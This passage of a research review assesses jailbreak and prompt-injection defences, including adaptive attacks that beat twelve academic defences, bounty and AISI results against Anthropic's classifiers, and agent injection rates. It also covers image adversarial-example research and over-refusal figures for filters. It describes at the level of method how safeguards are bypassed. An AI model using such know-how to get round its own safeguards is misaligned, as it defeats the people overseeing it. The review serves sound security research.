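| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker should not know about | MELON | 95% |
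| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every trial, on a different measure |

Against MELON, an attack that took no account of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the defence secret therefore helped a little, but not enough to matter to a persistent attacker.

The designers had mostly tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. Such tests are easy to pass. When Nasr and colleagues ran a standard list against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% of the attacks worked. Image researchers had largely stopped relying on such tests by 2020. Nasr and colleagues think researchers now test language model defences less rigorously than they tested image defences a decade ago.

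More than 500 people also entered an online contest that the team ran. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Together, the contestants broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69%. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets the combined efforts of hundreds of people against one program. Even so, surviving an automated test is weak evidence that a language model is secure. The result is the opposite of what researchers learned from images, where a simple program finds weaknesses better than any human.

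Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences to cover different techniques, so their results do not give a failure rate for the literature as a whole. They evaluated each defence with its designers' own test, plus some additions, so the scores cannot be used to rank the defences. Rando and colleagues had already complained that defences were hard to compare.

Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They gave their attacks ample computing power because they consider a defence insecure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. A developer who mainly wants to stop casual misuse may reasonably disagree, and the team does call filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

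### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

One of the best-documented safeguards in a commercial product is a set of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. In the original design, one filter checks the user's request, and another monitors the chatbot's answer as it is generated and cuts it off if it seems to be turning harmful. Anthropic trains both on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The list permits explanations of school chemistry, for instance, and forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

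Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two tests, which used different versions of the filters. In the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offered prizes, and asked for a single method that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

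Nobody obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got answers to more than six. The team traced one apparent complete success to an engineering error that had let the chatbot keep sending text for a moment after the filter flagged it. However, this strong prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

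The second test was automatic, and it used improved filters that Anthropic had trained to block information about chemical weapons. On kinds of jailbreak held back from training, the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal in every 260 requests, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The paper's most impressive human test used a different system, so these more favourable figures for refusals and computing don't apply to it.

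Anthropic later opened the filters to a public challenge, and this time someone beat them. According to AISI, a total of more than 3,700 hours of human attacks produced only one fully successful method. That success shows that several thousand hours of failed attacks are weak evidence that filters can't be beaten.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors and compares them with the older design. Testers again looked for one method that would work on a set of weapons questions, this time eight. The table counts a flaw as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

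| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the answer alongside the request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
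| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version saves money by using a small detector that costs almost nothing to run, because it reads internal activity the chatbot already produces as it writes. The detector passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the results of both determine whether the answer is blocked. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version. They found only one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, and found no method that made the chatbot answer all eight questions.

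The evidence that the production version is the hardest to break is weaker than it looks in the table. If that version were no better than the older design, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The filters also guarded different chatbots, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty rules between rounds. There is stronger evidence that the three newer systems together are harder to break than the older design, because testers found eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate.

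The reductions in computing and in refusals of ordinary requests are much clearer. The production version adds less than 1% to computing, if the older design added about as much as Sharma and colleagues had measured. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests, down from the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but most of that improvement came before the redesign, since the older system in this comparison refused only 0.073%. Cunningham and colleagues made strong filters efficient enough to run on all traffic, which may matter more in practice than a further cut in the number of flaws.

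### Whether a determined expert can still succeed

By late 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and these drew out forbidden information nearly as accurately as if the models had no safeguards. Its testers sometimes had advantages that a criminal would lack. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the guardrails, its internal rules on biological misuse, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. AISI's successes therefore show that the weaknesses existed, but are weaker evidence of whether an outsider would have found them.

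Bounty programmes can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants in one programme made 569,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-stage system without finding any. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In February 2026 AISI announced a fully automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. AISI believes it was the first automated attack to do so. The method also worked against the filter that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. This weakens any argument for a filter's robustness that rests on hours of human effort, because an automated attack may break a filter that people find hard to break.

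Developers report better results for models they released later in 2026. After the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June, the technology news site ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that specialist testing organisations had found none either. A thousand hours is a fairly short test for these filters. The 2025 prototype withstood testing for more than four times as long, and people then beat Constitutional Classifiers in the public challenge.

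SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle while companies, hackers and testers use the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic has since listed the cyber harms it does and does not expect Fable 5's filters to stop, and proposed a draft scale for jailbreak severity. A shared scale would at least let outsiders distinguish serious failures from those that are only embarrassing.

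*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), by outside researchers, tested the same model on a much wider range of harm. The researchers ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 resisted most of the attacks. Attacks that adjusted to the model's replies did best, while fixed disguises for a harmful request hardly ever worked. Nasr and colleagues had found the same difference in tests of academic defences, but in this study even the adaptive attacks mostly failed.

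OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, describes tests by four private organisations. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the company's internal rules, did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing software exploits. OpenAI says it has put countermeasures in place against these. It also calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and thinks that some universal ones probably exist for any system of this kind.

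A determined expert with good tools can probably still jailbreak any current model. The change since 2025 is that several competent teams have tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak in the strongest products.

### How much an attack costs

AISI's best-known comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse to the earlier system, because a working method was already public. Jailbreaking the later system took more than seven hours and required a new method. This roughly fortyfold increase comes from a single pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it is not a general rate of progress. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

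Anthropic's bounty programmes produced figures of a similar order. Testers who found universal jailbreaks in the older two-filter design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only universal jailbreak found in the single-filter design took 100 hours.

Seven hours of work would deter someone who is merely curious, but even a hundred would not delay a well-funded group for long. Only the first person to find a universal jailbreak has to spend that time. Anyone who gets the method from that person can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and repairs the flaw. A company that runs its own model can make such repairs and ban users who keep probing. A long discovery time gives more protection when the company does both quickly.

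Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly. Under two jailbreaks of the kind that got past the older filters, its score fell to 32.3% and 49.0%. A model that inaccurate would be a poor source for someone who needs reliable instructions for a dangerous procedure. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a better jailbreak could preserve more of the model's ability, and the jailbreaks AISI's testers used reduced accuracy very little.

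Defenders also need computing power for testing. One part of OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 processor-hours, the equivalent of one processor running for about 23 years. That estimate includes the computing for the model under attack but not for the programs that attacked it.

Filters also block some legitimate work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Filters block more legitimate work in computer security, where defenders often need to build a working exploit to find out how serious a flaw is. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under a programme for vetted security professionals.

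Anthropic handles some risky requests by passing them from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites early company figures showing that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, but it also describes the filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. Percentages like these show little about which users the filters affect. A biologist or a security engineer may run into them every day, while most other people never will.

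### Agents and hidden instructions

Fewer public tests have measured resistance to prompt injection in expert hours, so most of the evidence comes from collections of attacks. OpenAI and Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people try to mislead AI agents, took 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026. They tried them on agents that wrote code, used software tools or operated a computer. The attacks aimed to cause harms such as data theft or unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

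OpenAI's internal test gives a much more favourable figure, with GPT-6 Astra resisting 99.79% of hidden instructions, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The figure is more favourable partly because the internal test counts single attempts. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker who plants a thousand equally good injections can still expect about two to work, and an agent that reads the open web for many users may encounter a thousand.

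Both results probably overstate the protection against a skilled attacker. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and the internal test uses attacks from the same line of research. The Gray Swan attacks came from contests that ended months before GPT-6 Astra's release, so the contestants could not adapt their attacks to it. Nasr and colleagues found that a defence's success against old attacks poorly predicted its success against new ones. A new contest on GPT-6 Astra would provide better evidence than either score.

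Contest results also allow a rough test of whether more capable agents are more robust. AISI compared models' scores on science questions with how often attacks from an earlier public competition, which it had run with Gray Swan, succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model may even be easier to attack in some cases, for example if it can converse in a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not understand.

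### Where protection is strong and where it is weak

In its 2025 tests, AISI found that simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. It attributes the difference mostly to how much effort each company had put into building and testing its defences. FAR.AI's 2026 cost estimates showed a similar spread.

Protection also varies between models from the same company. OpenAI tested its models against a fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biological misuse, with the production filters switched off. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of them, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol 81.3%, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three, 73.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3%, but OpenAI had built the test from attacks designed to break its earlier models, so that figure exaggerates the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol still withstood FAR.AI's attacks, which suggests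 that its filters provided much of its protection.

A company may also relax the safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same underlying model with different levels of protection. Only Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has the additional safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. A result for one product therefore may not hold for another, even when both use the same model.

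Differences between kinds of misuse can be just as large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives an example in which a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours and one for other harmful content took ten minutes. Companies have concentrated on biology, and many of their filters cover nothing else. Biological weapons may also be easier to guard against because the dangerous requests have fewer innocent uses. Even within a single category, AISI found gaps, including malicious requests that some models answered without any jailbreak.

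Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to protect. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer cannot repair a copy on someone else's computer. Davies estimates that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The most promising safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI assessed this method on open-weight protein models in October 2026. It worked with little effect on the models' other abilities, but further training might undo it.

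This weakness also limits what strong filters on closed models can achieve. AISI argues that such filters are worth having even if they eventually fail, because they give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The delay lasts only until an unprotected model catches up. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

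## Whether the effort went to the right problems

Most of the adversarial robustness literature deals with a kind of attack that hardly anyone has seen outside research, although people do try to jailbreak chatbots. The evidence supports the complaint that the threat models image researchers chose neglected the problems that mattered. It gives much less support to the complaint that researchers kept inventing attacks when they should have built defences. Very roughly, 3% to 30% of the papers dealt with problems close enough to real products to have improved one directly.

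### Attacks, defences and the rest

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) contains the most detailed count of attacks and defences. Zhang labelled the works cited in 16 survey articles on the security and privacy of machine learning, mostly from leading security conferences, as attacks, defences or neither. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attacks and 518 defences.

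The ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which surveys are counted. Together, the surveys cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, including duplicates, or 1.4 attacks per defence. One survey, on attackers who cannot see inside the model, accounts for 172 of the attacks and only five of the defences. The ratio falls to 1.1 without that survey, and rises to 1.9 if a survey of certified defences is left out instead. Many of the works also concern stealing models or private data, which has little to do with robustness.

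Other counts cover narrower sets of papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, classified all 88 relevant papers published at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counts papers on altered inputs at two of those conferences in 2023. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* covers more than 400 papers from six machine learning and computer vision conferences over about three years, ending in 2021. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives rough totals for 2023 to 2025. The last row of the table comes from sorting 145 titles on the Waseda University list for August 2026.

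| Source | Papers covered | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Works cited in 16 surveys | 644 | 518 | 1.2 |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Four security conferences | 72% | 28% | 2.6 |
| *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* | Two security conferences | 21 | 4 | 5.3 |
| *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* | Machine learning conferences | at most 26% | 74% | at most 0.4 |
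| *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* | Vision conferences | at most 60% | 40% | at most 1.5 |
| *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* | Language models | over 400 | over 200 | about 2 |
| Waseda University | August 2026 titles | 58 | 50 | 1.2 |

Security conferences lean towards attacks, while machine learning conferences lean towards defences. Zhang's data show the same pattern, with 3.5 attacks per defence at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, and 0.8 at NeurIPS. Someone who reads only the security conferences will underestimate how much work has gone into defences, because much of the work on adversarial training and certified defences appeared elsewhere.

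The Waseda sample also gives a rough idea of how much work is neither attack nor defence. Besides the 58 attacks and 50 defences, 23 titles (16%) describe benchmarks or tests of existing systems, five (3%) describe theory, and nine are mixed or hard to place. Even if the sample were random, each share would have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points, so the small lead of attacks over defences could be chance. The sample is not random, because it contains the papers that the list's classifier scored highest and leaves out the other 81 from that month. Titles can also be misleading, since a paper that presents a new attack may include a defence against it.

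Even a clear surplus of attacks would not prove that researchers had misdirected their effort. Attack papers showed that most image defences did not work, and more defences of the same quality would have added little. Zhang considers a similar objection, that a young field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, but replies that researchers mapped areas such as adversarial examples long ago, and that the gap between attacks and defences should then have been closing but kept widening until 2021. The apparent narrowing since then may only reflect the time it takes surveys to cite new work. Zhang does not ask for equal numbers of attacks and defences, or for fewer attacks.

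### The move to language models

About 40% of the August 2026 titles concern language models, models that combine text with images, or agents and robots built on them. The share would be 62% if all 81 missing papers were on these subjects and 26% if none were. The true figure is probably above 40%, because the classifier tends to give papers on these subjects lower scores.

The share of papers about language models must have been small before 2022, since there were few chatbots to attack and prompt injection did not yet have a name. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 63% of the papers they reviewed tested attacks or defences on images. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on a database of 932 papers about attacks on language models and their safety, from January 2023 to June 2026. Carlini's list and its continuation grew by about 200 papers a month, or roughly 8,400 in that time. The database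 equals about 11% of that growth, but it is probably incomplete. If the share instead rose steadily from zero at the end of 2022 to 40% in August 2026, researchers wrote nearly 1,800 such papers over that period.

By these two estimates, language models and agents make up 6% to 11% of the 16,503 papers on the combined list. Researchers changed subject quickly once new targets appeared, but by then they had written thousands of papers about images.

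### Whether attackers behave this way

The best-known critique of those papers is *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). It came from inside the field, and one co-author was Goodfellow, whose one-step attack had made adversarial training practical. The group looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and could attack only with changes nobody would notice, but found no convincing example.

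Their argument starts from what real attackers need. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter while keeping the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and can write it from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. None of them starts with a randomly chosen picture and changes each pixel by at most 8/255.

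Papers often justified that limit with the example of a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows them over. Similarly, an impostor who must get past both a camera and a guard would prefer a good disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

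The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but can change many of its colour values by far more than the limit allows. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software engineer's commentary on the critique, cites an experiment in which the worst of ten random shifts and rotations, which an attacker could find by trial and error, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 72%.

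Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty defence papers that used the standard rules, but knew of no applied work that used those rules to secure a real system. They objected to papers that claimed to improve security, but not to studying small changes for other reasons, such as learning how networks generalise.

Apruzzese and colleagues later looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They studied a security company's image classifiers for detecting phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the classifiers gave inconclusive results for 9,174 pages, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers worked through about half of these pages until they had 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. Among those 100, the attackers had blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and changed the style of the company's name on 25.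 None of these changes required calculating a gradient, although the researchers concede that only the attackers know for certain how they made them.

The search covered only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. The study is therefore good evidence that crude methods are common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

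Facebook is a second case. Spammers there have to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before they reach the kind of content classifier that research papers usually attack. If they are blocked, they usually cannot tell which layer caught them. It is also hard for them to learn how the classifier behaves by sending it thousands of slightly different inputs, because the first layer is designed to stop that kind of automated activity.

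Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it sends to the target. The winners, a team of two, sent 320 queries and took 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone and sent 608 queries, but finished in 12 days. A criminal would presumably prefer the faster method, even though it used almost twice as many queries.

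*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) reports a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals used gradient-based adversarial examples to cause harm in a working product. By its count, more than 7,700 of the works that cite the 2013 discovery deal with adversarial examples in image classification. The lack of documented cases proves little, since victims may not notice an attack or may keep quiet about it. Criminals do attack machine learning systems. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, mention attackers who got past the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, to impersonate its customers, but that case does not show that attackers need image changes too small to see.

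Perhaps the clearest evidence that effort went to the wrong place is that some systems people have obvious reasons to attack received little attention. Someone who can fool a fraud detector stands to make money, which is rarely true of someone who can make an image classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. Yet only 5% of the 88 security papers dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review of attacks on models that use rows and columns of data, the usual format for bank records and insurance claims, covers just 53 papers, spread across 46 journals and conferences.

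In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini showed a slide that read "Who even is the adversary here?" Carlini distinguished between robustness in general, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks, and thought only work on the last still had a chance of success. Carlini ended by calling for more attacks and defences on practical systems. Research on jailbreaks and prompt injection has since provided both. Most of Gilmer and colleagues' objections don't apply to these attacks, because the attacker can type or hide whatever text might work.

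### What companies do about such attacks

Surveys of companies have consistently found that few use the defences in the literature. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked adequate ways to protect their models or detect attacks on them.

Two larger surveys help to explain this. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only five described something recognisable as an attack on machine learning. Three of those cases involved altered inputs, and respondents doubted that two of the three were deliberate. When asked about their main security worries, practitioners mentioned conventional problems such as stolen logins more often than attacks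 on models. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who explained not working on adversarial examples by asking "why prioritize this one?" when plenty of simpler attacks already got past detectors.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up survey that asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could see and do. Only 4.1% worked on a system that gave outsiders both the model itself and a way to submit inputs, which the usual threat model for images assumes. Attacks that need only the system's answers were possible for 34.6%. Eight of the 11 such attacks the researchers looked at needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, while most systems that accepted queries allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. These eight attacks would still fit within the limits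 of the roughly 24% of respondents who allowed more than 1,000 queries.

The 4.1% does not mean that research on fully informed attackers was wasted, because a defence that holds against them will also hold against attackers who know less. The survey also dates from mid-2023 and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Anyone can now download the weights of capable language models, so attackers of products built on those models may well have complete knowledge.

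Lack of danger only partly explains why companies did so little. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Almost none had ever tested a model against deliberate attacks before releasing it, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. Several thought of security as a separate profession, and it was often unclear who was responsible for it. People who wanted to learn about defences found little to read except research papers, and few defences that were ready to use. The researchers recruited through a freelancing website, so large companies with their own security teams may do better. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 professionals, found more concern among those with a background in security, but no clear link with a background in machine learning.

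Zhang takes seriously the explanation that the shortage is of people who turn defences into usable products, and these interviews support it. Adding a defence to a product can slow it down, make it less accurate or require new hardware. Academics have little reason to do that work, and companies that do it seldom publish the details. A count of papers could therefore exaggerate how neglected defence is in practice. Zhang answers that private engineering, however good, gives other people nothing to check or build on.

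### The case for a narrow problem

The advantage of artificial rules is that everyone can agree on whether a defence has failed. Without the 8/255 limit, nobody could have shown so clearly that most published defences did not work, and researchers might not have started designing an attack for each defence. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 survey that researchers often study rather artificial settings, but added that "already these settings are hard to solve". Rando and colleagues recommend small, formal problems for language models for much the same reason.

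Carlini and colleagues defended small changes to inputs as a minimum test, recognising that failing such a test is more informative than passing it. A defence that passed would still not have protected a car from a missing stop sign.

A narrow problem also yields less as more people work on it. Researchers learned from the first few hundred papers that small changes were very hard to resist and that their own tests were unreliable. Both lessons were clear by about 2020, before most of the papers were written. The next ten thousand could probably add little to them unless they raised robust accuracy or explained why it would not rise. The reply to the critics is therefore a better argument for doing some research on small changes than for doing so much of it.

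### What gets published and what gets corrected

Zhang thinks attacks are easier to publish because an attack only has to work once, on one model and under favourable conditions, while a defence has to withstand everything a reviewer can think of without making the model much worse. A newly released chatbot also gives attackers a new target. The ratios in the table fit this account for security conferences, but not for machine learning conferences, which published more defences than attacks. The ratios also count only published papers, so they cannot show whether reviewers preferred one kind of paper or researchers submitted more of it.

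Reports of individual decisions suggest that reviewers are sometimes too suspicious and sometimes too trusting. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes a defence paper that ICLR rejected in 2020 after a reviewer asked for an adaptive attack, although the researchers had already run one. They asked how to design a better one and got no answer. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted defences with plainly flawed tests two years in a row. Correcting each meant changing one to three lines of code. The 2024 paper suggests, as Carlini had in 2020, that reviewers prefer bold claims to modest ones.

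Papers that propose defences usually stay unchanged after the defences are broken. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) notes that these conferences have no clear place for papers that refute earlier ones. Its examples include Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, which has nearly 14,000 citations although one of its two inventors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Carlini and colleagues complained in 2019 that new defences often built on ones that others had already broken. They asked researchers to cite the corrected accuracy, such as 80% for a defence that originally claimed 99%. RobustBench does this for the networks it lists, but elsewhere readers have to find the refutation themselves. Nearly all the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke accepted the result, but they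 did so privately, which did not change the published papers.

Language model researchers often test defences on fixed lists of old attacks, a habit that image researchers had largely dropped by 2020. Nasr and colleagues' examples include work by Meta's Llama team and xAI.

There are exceptions. The designers of Progent, which limits the actions an AI agent may take without relying on the model to recognise an attack, ran adaptive attacks on part of their own system. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) repeated and extended the test with a different model. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was very small. An adapted attack should do at least as well as an ordinary one, so the lower figure may mean that the adapted attack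 was weak. Another group tested Progent on more realistic tasks and found that it blocked some legitimate actions.

### How much could have improved deployed systems

No one has classified the whole literature by usefulness, so this estimate is rough. The strictest reasonable definition of useful work includes only defences for language models and agents, because people use and attack those systems every day. Papers on them make up 6% to 11% of the literature, and roughly a third of those papers propose defences. By this definition, about 3% of all the papers are useful, or some 500.

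A generous definition counts all the work on language models, including attacks, since companies can use a new jailbreak to improve their filters. It also counts a fifth of everything else, because 20% of the security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined included experiments on real machine learning systems. The total is close to 30% of all papers, or nearly 5,000. This figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because the examined papers came from leading security conferences, which probably attract more practical work than the field as a whole.

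Both figures count papers that could have helped, and probably far fewer did. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen defences they broke. But the estimate leaves out indirect benefits, which may be larger than the direct ones. Several people who learned to test image defences properly later exposed weak defences for chatbots, using the same principle of adapting the attack to the defence. It is unknown how much safer that has made any product, because companies rarely disclose which published ideas they tried and kept.

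## Whether more effort buys more robustness

Neglect can explain the lag only if more work would have produced more robustness. For image classifiers, the gain per paper has fallen steeply since 2019, though not only because the problem is hard. Making language models larger does not reliably protect them on its own, but training them against attacks and letting them reason longer helps more. Companies that control a whole product have made the largest practical gains, but they also had an easier task than the image researchers.

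### Points per thousand papers

CIFAR-10 has the longest comparable record of scores, so we can use it to estimate roughly how much scores rose per paper. The paper counts come from Carlini's list and Waseda University's additions to it, except for the 2021 count, which is the minimum of 3,000 given by Croce and colleagues. The scores are the best on RobustBench at each date.

| Period | Papers added | Rise in robust accuracy | Points per thousand papers |
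|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2019 | 1,000 | 0% to 59.5% | 59.5 |
| November 2019 to 2021 | 2,000 | 59.5% to 66.6% | 3.5 |
| 2021 to September 2026 | 13,503 | 66.6% to 73.7% | 0.5 |

Most of the rise before November 2019 came from a single invention, multi-step adversarial training, which took the score from zero to 44%. The later periods are therefore a fairer comparison, and between them the return fell by more than five-sixths. Other reasonable inputs give similar results. Using Bunzel's higher record of 75.3% and a paper count that stops in September 2025 gives a late return of 0.8 points. If there were really 4,000 papers in 2021, the return before then falls to 2.3 points and the return since stays below 0.6.

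Points also become harder to gain as the score nears its limit, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 90%. From 2019 to 2021, each thousand papers closed about 12% of the remaining gap to that limit, but afterwards each thousand closed less than 3%. The shrinking gap therefore explains only a small part of the fall.

### Why the calculation cannot show cause

Hardly any of the later papers were attempts to raise this score. Croce and colleagues plotted 54 networks from the CIFAR-10 ranking in 2021, and Bunzel counted 98 in July 2026. The ranking is not a complete record of attempts, but it gained only 44 networks while the literature gained about 13,500 papers. Some papers could not have raised the CIFAR-10 record because they were about other problems. The papers that Waseda University added for August 2026 include one on clothing patterns that hide people from detectors and one on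 an attack that keeps a speech model talking without end.

Part of the fall therefore reflects researchers moving to other problems. But some may have moved because work on robustness no longer yielded much, in which case the low returns caused the loss of effort rather than resulting from it.

Computing power and data grew along with the literature. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic images, which came from image generators that other researchers had built for other purposes. Without the added computing power and data, the same papers would probably have produced a smaller gain, so even half a point per thousand papers may overstate their contribution.

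The calculation also treats all papers alike. A defence that fails against the first serious attack adds to the paper count without raising the score. A good attack can lower the score, as one did for the network with MeanSparse. If Carlini was right in 2020 that conferences kept accepting poorly tested defences, the average paper is a poor guide to what a careful extra project would achieve.

### Compute and data for image classifiers

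Bartoldson and colleagues separated some of these causes by experiment. They trained one type of network in eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures, which gave 233 combinations of network and training set. To the results they fitted a formula that, for perfect synthetic pictures, reduces to

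$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here L is the loss, which in this study combines performance on clean and attacked pictures, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training pictures. The other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither reduces E.

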